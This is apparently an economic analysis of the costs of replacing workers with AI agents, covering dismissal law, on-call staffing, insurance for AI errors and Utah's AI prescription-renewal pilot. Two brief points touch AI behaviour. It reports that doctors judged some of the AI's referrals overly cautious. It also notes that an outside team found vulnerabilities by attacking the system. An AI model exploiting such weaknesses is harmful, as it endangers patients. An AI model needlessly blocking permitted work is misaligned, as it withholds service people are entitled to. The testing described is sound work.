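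The European Commission's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) reports that companies are less likely to adopt AI in countries with stricter employment protection. The relationship is weaker for modular digital technologies, which require less reorganization. It is strongest among large, established companies. Young and fast-growing companies adopt more AI.

### Hiring less but reorganizing more slowly

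These results can be reconciled if employment protection makes employers want to automate but also keeps them from reorganizing quickly enough to profit. Suppose an agent for a team of ten costs $120,000 a year and does 30 percent of the work. The employer can eventually do without three posts, each costing $64,800 a year, but the agent saves money only once two are empty. If a quarter of the team quits each year, this takes less than ten months. If dismissal is too expensive and only one worker in twenty leaves each year, it takes about four years, and the employer would do better to wait to buy the agent. A new company could hire seven people instead of ten and save money from the start.

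The Commission's findings fit this explanation, since protection seems to matter most at the companies with the most staff to reorganize. The timing in the patent study fits too. Bena and colleagues found no effect in the year a state adopted the exception or the year after, but a growing effect from the second year onward. Companies had time to develop new methods while staff left voluntarily.

But the explanation does not account for the disagreement about robots, because Presidente's study and the one by Traverso and colleagues both measured robot adoption and found opposite average effects. Their results are more consistent when they compare sectors. Employment protection is more favorable to robot adoption in sectors where an inflexible workforce costs employers the most, either because demand is volatile or because expensive equipment gives workers more bargaining power. Comparing sectors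 is also more reliable than ranking countries, because sectors in the same country share its tax and education systems.

As with other country comparisons, differences besides dismissal law could explain the Commission's result. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, found that French firms report much lower AI adoption than firms elsewhere in the euro area, even after accounting for company size and industry. French firms were more likely than others to cite concerns about data, privacy and ethics as barriers. Those concerns could lower adoption in a country with strict dismissal law even if the law had no effect.

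Robots are also an imperfect guide to AI agents. Presidente cites a study which found that strict employment protection reduces the size and growth of sectors that rely heavily on information and communications technology. Presidente argues that this doesn't contradict the robot results, because companies use such technology for many purposes besides automation. The same is true of AI. A company can give employees a chatbot to help them write emails without reorganizing, so dismissal law should hardly affect its use. An agent that takes over three in ten jobs does require reorganization, which makes it more like the technologies for which the Commission found the strongest negative relationship.

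Over the next two or three years, strict job protection seems likely to slow displacement at large, established employers. New companies should be less affected, and could take business from the established ones. Over a decade the effect could reverse, as workers in protected posts retire or resign and employers decide not to replace them.

### AI and young workers in Sweden and France

If exit costs matter, AI should reduce hiring in protected labor markets and mostly leave existing employees in their jobs. Evidence from Sweden and France is broadly consistent with this.

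*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly tax declarations covering every employee in Sweden to compare occupations with high and low AI exposure at the same employer, so a company-wide hiring freeze could not produce the differences between them. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of workers over 50 had risen 1.3 percent. Lodefalk and colleagues write in ProMarket that the decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and the change in separations was about a quarter as large.

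Swedish employers generally have to dismiss the newest staff first, so the person who loses a job may not be the one whose work the agent does. If an agent takes over a senior employee's work, the employer may have to dismiss a junior colleague and retrain the senior one for that post, which adds a training cost to the exit cost. The rule could disadvantage young workers even if AI affected all ages equally, and Lodefalk and colleagues accept that it may explain part of the age gap. But the rule would affect young workers mainly through dismissals of recent hires, and most of the change was in hiring.

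The Swedish estimates have other weaknesses. Employment in exposed occupations was already on a different trend before ChatGPT, but for young workers that trend was upward, so it does not explain the later fall. Lodefalk and colleagues also could not see which employers used AI.

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report similar results in a Banque de France article, *Generative AI* (October 2026). Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with more of the tasks. Contract terminations have also fallen. Total employment at companies that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other companies. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

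Terminations can fall without jobs becoming safer. Recent hires tend to leave more often than long-serving staff, so terminations fall when companies hire fewer people. Workers also resign less when there are fewer vacancies. A fall in permanent hiring could partly be a switch to temporary contracts, as one would expect if employers want to avoid exit costs while they find out what AI can do.

Task characteristics complicate the French evidence, as they do the freelance evidence. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs, and says that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. The Swedish job advertisements do not support that link, because after ChatGPT, exposed occupations saw a significant further fall in postings only where people could not work from home.

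The bigger difficulty is that American companies show the same pattern without strict dismissal laws. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), which Lodefalk and colleagues cite, found that companies adopting AI cut junior employment mainly by hiring less, while senior employment hardly changed. Hiring and training costs could explain the pattern in both countries. Strong protection does not guarantee the pattern either, since research on Finland using a similar method found no comparable decline among young workers.

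Union agreements often protect long-serving staff, so differences in union membership within the United States allow a partial test of the effect of exit costs. Meng and Chen divided state-level industries by union membership. Young workers' relative employment in exposed industries fell by about 20 percent where membership was above the median and 15 percent where it was below. Exit costs would produce a difference in this direction, but Meng and Chen chose the comparison after seeing their main results and do not present it as causal evidence. Their data also cannot distinguish unfilled posts from dismissals or lapsed contracts.

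A change in the law would be a better test. According to The Connexion's *Plans for new French youth worker contract that makes firing easier criticised*, the French employers' federation Medef has proposed a permanent contract for young people that an employer could end without cause during the first three years. This would make young workers cheaper to hire but also easier to replace. If exit costs are holding back hiring in occupations exposed to AI, the contract should raise hiring there more than elsewhere. If employers have stopped hiring because AI already does the work for less than the salary, the contract should make little difference.

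## Estimating the cost of on-call and round-the-clock cover

An employer pays severance once, when a job ends, but pays for cover for every hour a service is open. When a night receptionist gets few calls, most of the wage pays for availability. Payroll records don't list that share separately, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the schedule and the number of calls.

### Staffing one seat at all hours

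Keeping one seat occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time workers at 40 hours each, before accounting for leave and sickness. If a full-time employee is at work for about 1,900 hours a year, covering all 8,760 hours takes 4.6 workers. The new hire in the earlier example costs $64,800 a year, or about $34 for each hour at work. At that rate, one seat costs about $298,000 a year, excluding extra pay for nights.

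Only 40 of the week's 168 hours are ordinary office hours. If an agent covered nights and weekends and people kept the weekday shift, the seat would need 1.1 workers instead of 4.6. The employer could avoid exit costs by giving the agent each night worker's shifts as that person quits. The whole-worker problem is also smaller than in a daytime team, because the night shift is already a separate job.

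This assumes that answering calls is the whole job. A hotel's night clerk also lets in guests who have lost their keys and deals with fire alarms, so the hotel would still need somebody in the building.

### When employers must pay for standby time

Having someone on call at home can be much cheaper than having them at a desk, depending partly on what the law counts as work. In the US, eCFR's *§ 785.17 On-call time* counts employees as working if they must stay on the employer's premises, or so close that they cannot use the time effectively for their own purposes. Employees who only have to leave word of where they can be reached are not working.

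Under the US Department of Labor's *Hours Worked* (2016), a telephone operator on a shift shorter than 24 hours is working the whole time, even if allowed to sleep between calls. On shifts of 24 hours or more, the employer can exclude up to eight hours of sleep a day from working time if it supplies a bed, the employee agrees, and the employee can usually sleep for five hours without interruption. Round-the-clock cover by 24-hour shifts can therefore take 112 paid hours a week instead of 168.

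Many arrangements fall between these cases. The US Department of Labor's *On-Call Time* describes an apartment maintenance worker who carries a pager and must stay within a certain number of miles. Whether those hours count as work depends on the facts. If employees must stay at home to answer customers' calls, the department accepts any reasonable agreement that covers the time spent on calls and makes some allowance for their restricted freedom.

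Software engineers who meet certain tests are exempt from federal minimum wage and overtime rules, according to the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #17E* (2024). The minimum salary to qualify is low, at $684 a week according to Mondaq's *Overtime Overturned*. Federal law therefore lets a company put most salaried engineers on call without extra pay.

In the European Union, standby at a workplace away from home is always working time. Standby anywhere else counts in full only if the employer's constraints very significantly limit what workers can do with their free time, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 35/21* (2021). One of the two cases concerned a German firefighter who had 20 minutes to reach the city boundary in uniform. The court left national judges to decide whether the standby counted, and they must consider both the response time and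 how often calls come.

The EU directive does not govern pay, so employers may pay less for quiet hours than for busy ones. But hours that count as working time go toward the average weekly limit of 48 hours, so the employer may need more people to provide the same cover. An agent that takes most of the calls could also make human standby cheaper, because infrequent interruptions are one reason to classify standby time as rest.

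### What employers pay for on-call duty

Most American doctors get no extra pay for being on call. Marit Health's *Call Pay in Medicine* puts the share who do at 19 percent. The sample was 8,385 full-time salaries that physicians chose to submit between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Highest on-call pay, by physician specialty*, so it may not be representative.

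Becker's ASC Review's *Physician on-call pay by specialty* reports that, among doctors who receive call pay, radiologists average $1,845 per call day and neurosurgeons $2,045. Paying one radiologist at the radiologists' average rate every day would cost about $673,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the receptionist's seat. Call pay is a poor guide to workload. Radiology Business' *Radiologists 2nd among specialties with highest on-call pay* notes that kidney and infectious disease specialists often have some of the heaviest call schedules but receive little or no stipend.

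Unpaid standby is a problem for the forecast because eliminating it would not reduce the payroll. *The anesthesiology on-call problem*, in Becker's ASC Review, cites a median of 24 unpaid on-call hours a week in data from MGMA, an association of medical practice managers. An agent that removed those hours would make the job more pleasant and perhaps easier to fill.

On-call pay for software engineers also varies. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Oncall Compensation for Software Engineers* reports £750 a week at The Guardian newspaper, while many other companies treat on-call duty as part of the job. In *Uncovering the mysteries of on-call*, a survey report from incident.io, which sells incident-response software, the average flat rate was $540 a week. Spread over the 128 hours outside a normal working week, that is about $4.20 an hour, an eighth of the cost of someone at a desk. An agent can therefore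 save far more by replacing a person who sits awake waiting than by replacing an engineer who sleeps with a phone nearby.

### Why small desks pay most for idle time

Calls arrive at random, so a desk with just enough staff for the average hour would soon have a very long queue. It needs spare capacity, and the standard way to calculate how much is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang. Let *E* be the average amount of work arriving, measured as calls per hour times the length of a call in hours, and let *m* be the number of staff. The probability that a caller has to wait is

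$$P = \frac{\dfrac{E^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-E}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{E^k}{k!}+\dfrac{E^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-E}}$$

Ten six-minute calls an hour amount to one hour of work, so *E* is 1. With two staff, the numerator is 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so a third of callers wait even though staff are busy only half the time. One person could not do the job, because they would have no slack and the queue would keep growing.

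At a hundred calls an hour, *E* is 10. With twelve staff, 45 percent of callers wait, and adding a thirteenth cuts that to 29 percent. The table also includes a night desk that gets two calls an hour, with each staffed hour costed at $34.

| | Night desk | Small desk | Large desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an hour | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Staff | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Share of time busy | 20% | 50% | 77% |
| Callers who wait | 20% | 33% | 29% |
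| Average wait for those callers | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Staff cost per call | $17.00 | $6.80 | $4.42 |

The six minutes of work on each call cost $3.40 at every desk. The rest of the cost of a call is pay for idle time, which is $13.60 at the night desk and about $1 at the large desk. If a vendor charges by the call, the employer no longer pays for that idle time. An agent with an all-in cost of $6 a call would be cheaper than people at the night desk and the small desk but not at the large one, even though the calls are identical.

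A useful shortcut to estimate staff is to add the square root of *E* to *E*. This gives 2 staff for the small desk and about 13 for the large one. For a thousand calls an hour, it gives 110 staff, who would be busy 91 percent of the time. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces this square-root rule to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. Because spare capacity grows more slowly than the work, a forecaster needs the number of calls at each desk in each hour, not the company's total.

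Erlang C assumes that callers wait until someone answers. Real callers hang up, which affects the queue, as Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum emphasize in *Telephone Call Centers*. The Erlang-A variant allows for hanging up but assumes that those callers never call back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) compares Erlang-A with a model that includes the effect of congestion on later demand at call centers for SNAP, the American food-assistance program. Erlang-A's staffing recommendations were up to 84 percent too low. Good human cover can therefore cost much more than the simple formula suggests when people must eventually get through.

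### When a person has to stay available

The saving shrinks if someone must stay on duty for calls an agent cannot handle. Suppose ten sites each have one person at a night desk for twelve hours, and each desk gets two six-minute calls an hour. Each desk costs about $149,000 a year. An agent costs $1 a call, excluding the cost of checking its ordinary work, and immediately passes a fifth of calls to a person. As before, no more than a fifth of callers who need a person should have to wait.

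| Night cover for ten sites | People on duty | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person at each site | 10 | $1,489,000 |
| An agent, with one person still at each site | 10 | $1,577,000 |
| A shared desk without an agent | 4 | $596,000 |
| An agent with a shared backup desk | 2 | $385,000 |

If each site keeps its own backup, the agent saves nothing and adds $88,000 in fees. With shared backup, the total falls by about $1.1 million, or 74 percent. But sharing a desk without AI would save $893,000, so the agent accounts for only the remaining $210,000. It accounts for more if the sites could not have pooled their calls without it, perhaps because each receptionist knew things about the site that the agent can look up.

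The backup could also be on call at home. This wouldn't work well if a fifth of calls needed a person, since each site would wake someone almost five times a night. If only one call in a hundred needed a person, the ten sites together would produce between two and three such calls a night. One person could take them for $28,000 a year at the average software rate, bringing the total to about $116,000. Ten separate on-call rotas would bring it to $368,000.

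The share of calls that an agent hands over can matter more than the agent's price. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where human workers supervised an agent through 11,069 chats considered suitable for AI. The agent resolved 35.0 percent without any escalation. In another 12.3 percent, the supervisor stepped in before the system requested help, often at early signs of frustration. Service was faster, but customers gave lower ratings.

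If the night desks had the same 65 percent escalation rate, the shared backup would need three people and the total cost would be $534,000, only $61,000 less than a shared desk without an agent. The Alibaba rate may be too high for the night desks, because a supervisor who is already watching can intervene in cases that would have ended well anyway.

Calls that reach a person may also take longer than average. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models chatbots as unable to make a "warm transfer", in which the first agent introduces the customer to the next. If the employee has to start from the beginning and takes twelve minutes instead of six, the share of escalated callers who wait at the two-person backup desk rises from 7 to 23 percent. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds that a growing backlog could tire the staff and make them less accurate, an effect its model leaves out.

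### Answering phones after hours

Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*, report on their own practice in Florida, which began sending all incoming calls to an AI system in March 2026. The system costs $2,000 a month, answers at all hours, takes down details and passes anything it cannot finish to staff. The backlog of unresolved messages fell from more than 500 to fewer than 10.

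The savings are less certain. Espinosa and colleagues estimate that the practice would need eight full-time call staff without the system and needs three with it, which would save $216,500 in the first year. Eight is the estimated number of staff needed to handle the call volume, not a count of people who lost their jobs.

The call volume figures are also hard to reconcile. The practice reports 400 to 500 calls a day, but the system logged an average of 63.8 encounters. With 450 six-minute calls over an eight-hour day, Erlang C would indeed give eight staff at the standard used for the small desk. Handling only the logged encounters would take two or three. If the logged figure is the true volume, the three remaining employees could have managed without the AI, and the practice would be spending an extra $24,000 a year for better service.

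Reviewers of 837 calls estimated that 35 to 50 percent would need a person even if the system had full access to the practice's records and schedules. Most of the calls that need a person can wait until morning. Only 12 of the 837 calls, or 1.4 percent, were clinical or urgent. This urgent share is the relevant one for night cover, and a practice that already has a doctor on call may not need to add any backup.

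Many after-hours agents work hours that nobody covered before. *Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model* examined 10,665 inquiries to a hospital's general AI agent between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when medical staff were largely unavailable. Appointments accounted for 42.3 percent of them. BT is selling a round-the-clock AI receptionist to British tradespeople and shops, but a plumber who buys it to catch missed calls does not displace a receptionist. Mobile News' *BT launches AI receptionist for businesses on any UK network* repeats BT's estimate that unanswered calls cost businesses £3.7 billion a year, but that figure comes from BT's own survey and measures lost sales, not wages.

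### Responding to software incidents

When a website fails at night, an AI agent can read the logs, look for the cause and perhaps restart a service. To estimate the saving, a forecaster needs to know what the company would stop paying for. Flat payments for time on call were the most common arrangement in the incident.io survey, at 71 percent, while payment per incident accounted for 2 percent. An agent that handled half the alerts would therefore let engineers sleep more, but it usually wouldn't change what the company pays for standby.

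The Guardian has two engineers on call each week. If each receives £750 a week, this costs £78,000 a year. The newspaper would save half of that if an agent made it comfortable with only one on call, and nothing if it still wanted two.

An agent could also save money by giving engineers longer to respond. According to engineering forum posts collected in ilert's *On call compensation 2026*, Google pays engineers for 40 minutes of each on-call hour outside office hours if they must respond within five minutes, and for 20 minutes if they have half an hour. At those rates, an agent that could keep a service running for the first half hour would halve the cost of standby without removing anyone from the rota.

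Few of these savings would come from cutting jobs, because most on-call engineers also work full time during the day. Companies with separate night-shift operations teams could save more, because they pay people to monitor systems overnight.

### Reading medical scans overnight

Overnight scan reading is expensive to cover, and AI performance on some of this work has been measured well. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* found that demand for emergency chest X-rays was lowest between midnight and 7 a.m. Across 19,641 cases, the AI took a median of 10.6 seconds per image, while radiologists' reports took 3.3 hours. But the radiologists' time includes backlogs and overnight delays, and the AI was only looking for rib fractures, not writing a full report.

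Human reports written at night also contain errors. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, senior doctors reviewed trainees' reports on 993 overnight examinations. They disagreed with 14.5 percent, and 5.6 percent had discrepancies serious enough to affect treatment. A hospital that already relies on provisional reports at night could in principle accept them from an AI system, if the system could handle the full range of scans and somebody accepted the malpractice risk.

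False alarms limit how much human cover the hospital could give up. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews a study in which AI caught 98 percent of abnormal X-rays in one dataset, compared with 48 percent for radiologists, but correctly cleared only 38 percent of normal ones. A radiologist would still have had to look at 62 of every 100 normal images. Another study in the review reported a 43.7 percent cut in costs over five months. A forecaster cannot simply apply that percentage to night work, because much of the cost there is for keeping someone available.

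Current tools mostly help the radiologist who is already on duty. In *How AI-Enabled Triage Helps Navigate Weekend Call Duties in Radiology* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), the physician Raza Mushtaq describes weekend shifts that may begin with 60 to 70 waiting cases, which AI helps sort by urgency. The company Aidoc has published results covering more than 20,000 cases for a system that drafts whole reports, but *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes the system as still investigational.

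None of these results measures a reduction in overnight staffing. If staffing does fall, it will probably fall first at groups that read scans remotely for many hospitals. A hospital with one radiologist on call cannot cut that position without giving up human cover altogether, but a group with six on duty could drop to five once AI saved enough of their time.

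## Estimating liability and insurance for workers and agents

If a radiologist misses a fracture, the patient can sue the radiologist and usually the hospital. Insurance against such claims is part of the cost of employing a radiologist. An AI system that reads the scans instead will also miss some fractures, so a forecaster needs to estimate how much of the worker's premium the employer would stop paying and how much the agent's mistakes would cost.

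### What insurers charge for a worker

Medical malpractice insurance is a clear example of a premium charged per person. Insurers set the premium for each practitioner by specialty, location and coverage limit. In the United States, annual premiums can be well over $100,000 for an obstetrician in an expensive area, but may be less than $10,000 for a family doctor in a cheaper area and a few hundred dollars for a nurse. Part-time doctors may get a discount, but otherwise the premium depends little on hours worked.

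Professional indemnity insurance covers faulty work or advice by people such as lawyers, engineers and consultants. American insurers usually charge law firms by the lawyer, at a rate that depends on the kind of law they practice. They charge consulting and software firms mostly by revenue, so a consultancy that replaces an analyst with an agent and bills its clients the same amount pays the same premium.

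Workers' compensation insurance covers injuries at work. The insurer multiplies payroll by a rate for the type of work and adjusts the result for the employer's claims record. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the insurance averages 1.3 percent of wages, but it costs far more for roofers and far less for office clerks. At a rate of 0.2 percent, insuring a clerk who earns $50,000 costs $100 a year. An employer that replaces the clerk with software saves that $100, but the saving is largest in physical jobs, which a software agent can't do.

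| Insurance | Usual basis for the premium | If an agent replaces one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Medical malpractice | Each practitioner | The practitioner's premium stops, but the agent needs cover |
| Lawyers' indemnity (US) | Each lawyer | The same |
| Indemnity for consultants and software firms | Revenue | No change if revenue holds up |
| Workers' compensation | Payroll and type of work | Falls with pay |
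| Employment practices liability | Number of employees | Falls slightly |

Employment practices liability insurance covers claims by staff for discrimination, wrongful dismissal and similar wrongs. If the exit cost already includes the expected cost of disputes, a forecaster should leave out the part of the premium that covers them.

For most office jobs, these premiums are too small to affect the forecast. Saving $100 in workers' compensation premiums raises the $64,800 break-even cost in the earlier example by less than 0.2 percent. Liability matters mainly in medicine, law, engineering and other work where one mistake can cost more than a year's pay.

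### Why the cost can outlast the worker

Employers are generally liable for employees' negligence in the course of their work. An injured customer cannot sue software, so they have to sue whoever chose, configured or supplied it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

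Suppose a clinic pays $12,000 a year to insure a doctor. Of that, $8,000 covers expected claims and legal costs, and $4,000 covers the insurer's expenses and profit. If an agent took over all of the doctor's work and made the same mistakes, the clinic would still face the $8,000 in expected claims and legal costs. A forecaster who counts the full $12,000 as a saving and adds nothing to the agent's cost therefore overstates the saving from replacement by at least $8,000. High premiums make a job a better candidate for displacement only if the agent makes fewer or less costly mistakes, or if somebody else pays for them.

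The whole-worker problem applies here too. A doctor who no longer handles prescription renewals still needs a full malpractice policy for everything else.

Replacing a contractor with an agent can even increase the client's liability. Suppose a freelance engineer with $1 million of indemnity cover makes a $200,000 mistake. The client can recover the loss from the engineer's insurer. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees, so if an agent made the same mistake, a client paying $30,000 a year for it would recover only $30,000 and lose $170,000. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 percent per year, this adds $1,700 to the agent's expected yearly cost.

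### How an insurer prices shared errors

An insurer has to collect enough to pay expected claims, cover its own expenses and reward investors for the capital it keeps in reserve for bad years. Leaving out expenses, a simple version of the price is

$$\text{Premium} = \text{expected claims} + k B$$

*B* is the capital the insurer holds beyond expected claims, and *k* is the yearly return investors require on it. Shared errors hardly affect expected claims, but they can make *B* far larger.

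If a thousand practitioners each have an independent 1 percent risk per year of causing a $100,000 claim, their insurer can expect ten claims a year, costing $1 million in total. The standard deviation is about $0.3 million, so most years are close to the average. If one agent does all their work instead, and has a 1 percent risk per year of a fault that causes all thousand claims at once, the average is still $1 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other, so the standard deviation is about $10 million.

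Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. If *N* practitioners each have a probability *p* of causing a claim of size *L*, and any two of them have a correlation *c* between their claims, then

$$\text{standard deviation} = L\sqrt{N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)c]}$$

With a thousand practitioners, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $0.3 million to $1 million, and a correlation of 0.1 to $3.2 million.

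To estimate the effect on the premium, suppose the insurer must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, the European solvency standard, and investors want an 8 percent return.

| | Thousand independent practitioners | One agent with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $1.9 million | $100 million |
| Capital beyond expected claims | $0.9 million | $99 million |
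| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.07 million | $7.9 million |
| Premium before expenses | $1.07 million | $8.9 million |

The premium per practitioner replaced rises from about $1,070 to $8,920. The higher figure is close to a worst case, because a large insurer also covers unrelated risks, such as house fires and car crashes, and can use the same capital to support them all. But an insurer that covers fifty companies whose agents all run on the same AI model gets much less diversification than fifty customers would normally provide.

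In this example, making the agent reliable enough to cut the risk of the shared fault from 1 percent to 0.6 percent lowers the premium by only 4 percent, because most of the premium pays for capital. But halving the size of the loss halves the premium.

The loss depends partly on how quickly someone notices the fault. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a day, a faulty update affects 2 percent of them, and one affected case in fifty leads to a $100,000 claim. If the company finds the fault after three days, it can expect claims of $120,000. If it takes sixty days, it can expect $2.4 million. Human reviewers add to the cost of the agent, but they can reduce the liability cost by finding faults sooner.

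A limit on the policy also lowers the premium, but it leaves the rest of the loss with the company. With a $5 million limit, the premium in the example would be about $450,000, and the company would bear another $950,000 a year in expected losses. A company with only $20 million in assets would go bankrupt before paying the full $95 million, so its own expected loss is about $200,000 and its victims bear the other $750,000. Agents therefore look cheaper to small companies with few assets than to large ones with more.

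Insurance limits matter more for agents than for people. American malpractice policies often pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. A thousand doctors with such policies have up to $3 billion of annual coverage between them, while one agent doing their work under the same policy has up to $3 million. That may fall to $1 million if the policy treats all claims from one fault as a single claim.

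### What companies can buy

It used to be unclear whether ordinary liability policies covered AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard wording for insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk reported strong interest from insurers and expected them to adopt the exclusions quickly. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to implementing them.

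The exclusions differ in scope. The law firm Fenwick describes one that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. An insurer can add either form or neither, so a forecaster has to read the employer's policy.

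The standard definition applies to any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses", such as text and code. This includes practically every agent built on a language model. The policy could pay for a libel about a competitor if a clerk published it, but exclude the same libel if an agent did.

General liability insurance mostly doesn't cover professional mistakes, so the wording of its indemnity policy matters more to a law firm or an engineering consultancy. Fenwick compares the present situation to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers found that old policies might cover hacking, then excluded it, and eventually sold separate policies for it. If AI follows the same course, companies will be able to insure more of the risk, but will pay separately for cover that insurers had included in ordinary policies without pricing it.

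Munich Re has for several years sold insurance that pays when an AI model fails to reach an agreed level of performance, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering similar cover through Lloyd's of London. This cover suits a company worried that its agent will get worse, but it may not pay when an agent performs as promised and still makes an expensive mistake.

Certification is meant to help insurers distinguish safer agents from riskier ones. AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, combines an outside audit of a vendor's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent. The company has advertised cover of up to $50 million, which would pay half of the $100 million loss in the earlier example. An insurer can learn something from a certificate about how often the vendor's product is likely to fail, but much less about the risk that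 a customer will connect that product to the wrong database.

For a break-even calculation, the agent's liability cost is the premium plus the employer's expected losses that the policy doesn't cover, including the deductible, excluded losses and losses above the limit.

### Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah has been testing these arrangements with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the system renew about 190 common medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system cannot issue new prescriptions, change doses or handle controlled substances.

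A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks it against pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Under the original agreement, doctors would review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reached a pharmacy, every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it did, and then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

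Utah licensing officials agreed not to act against Doctronic for practicing without a license, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Injured patients kept all their legal remedies, including the right to sue Doctronic, and the company agreed to cover any claims against the state agencies involved. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under a licensed doctor's name, and companies in the program must insure against malpractice by the AI or set aside money to pay claims themselves.

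Doctronic chose to insure its AI. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz promised in *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions* that the company "will take the risk" whether or not the AI causes a problem.

Doctronic's terms of service initially disclaimed liability for harm from its products, according to the health law scholar Michelle Mello in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. A malpractice policy is worth less to a patient who has signed away the right to claim on it, though a court might not enforce such a term. Utah now forbids such broad disclaimers. The state's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, lists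 changes to the company's terms that clarify liability.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report results from the pilot's first five months. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
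| – First doctor agreed | 655 |
| – First doctor wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| – Both doctors had doubts | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| – Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| – Doctor considered it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with the AI in 91 percent of cases, and at least one of the two doctors agreed in 97 percent. The higher figure is biased upward because only the doubtful cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The state's presentation reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

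If the system could issue renewals by itself, doctors would still see the 280 cases it referred to them. Reviewing 5 to 10 percent of the rest would add 36 to 72 more, so doctors would handle about a third of the original number. But seven months after the launch, the company was still in the first phase, with doctors approving every renewal, even though Doctronic tells patients in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that a doctor does not need to approve each one.

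The state has also made the first phase harder to complete by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines. If these groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, the total is 2,250. Separate counts also make sense for an insurer, since 250 safe renewals of vitamin D would be little evidence that blood thinners would be renewed safely.

The results are encouraging about the system's judgment but can't establish what it should cost to insure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, and rates the system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, a doctor approved all of those renewals, so the results are evidence about the AI and a doctor working together. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement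 rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently.

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If it can afford to spend $1 of that on claims, and a serious injury costs $100,000, it can tolerate at most one such injury in 100,000 renewals. If no serious injury occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 2,250 cases without a serious injury, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 750. Showing that it is no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such cases. Insurers can start with claims from doctors' ordinary work, but those claims don't measure how likely the AI is to repeat one mistake across thousands of patients.

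An outside team attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities, which the state judged unlikely to harm typical users. An insurer might give them more weight, because anyone who finds a way to trick the system can publish it for others to copy.

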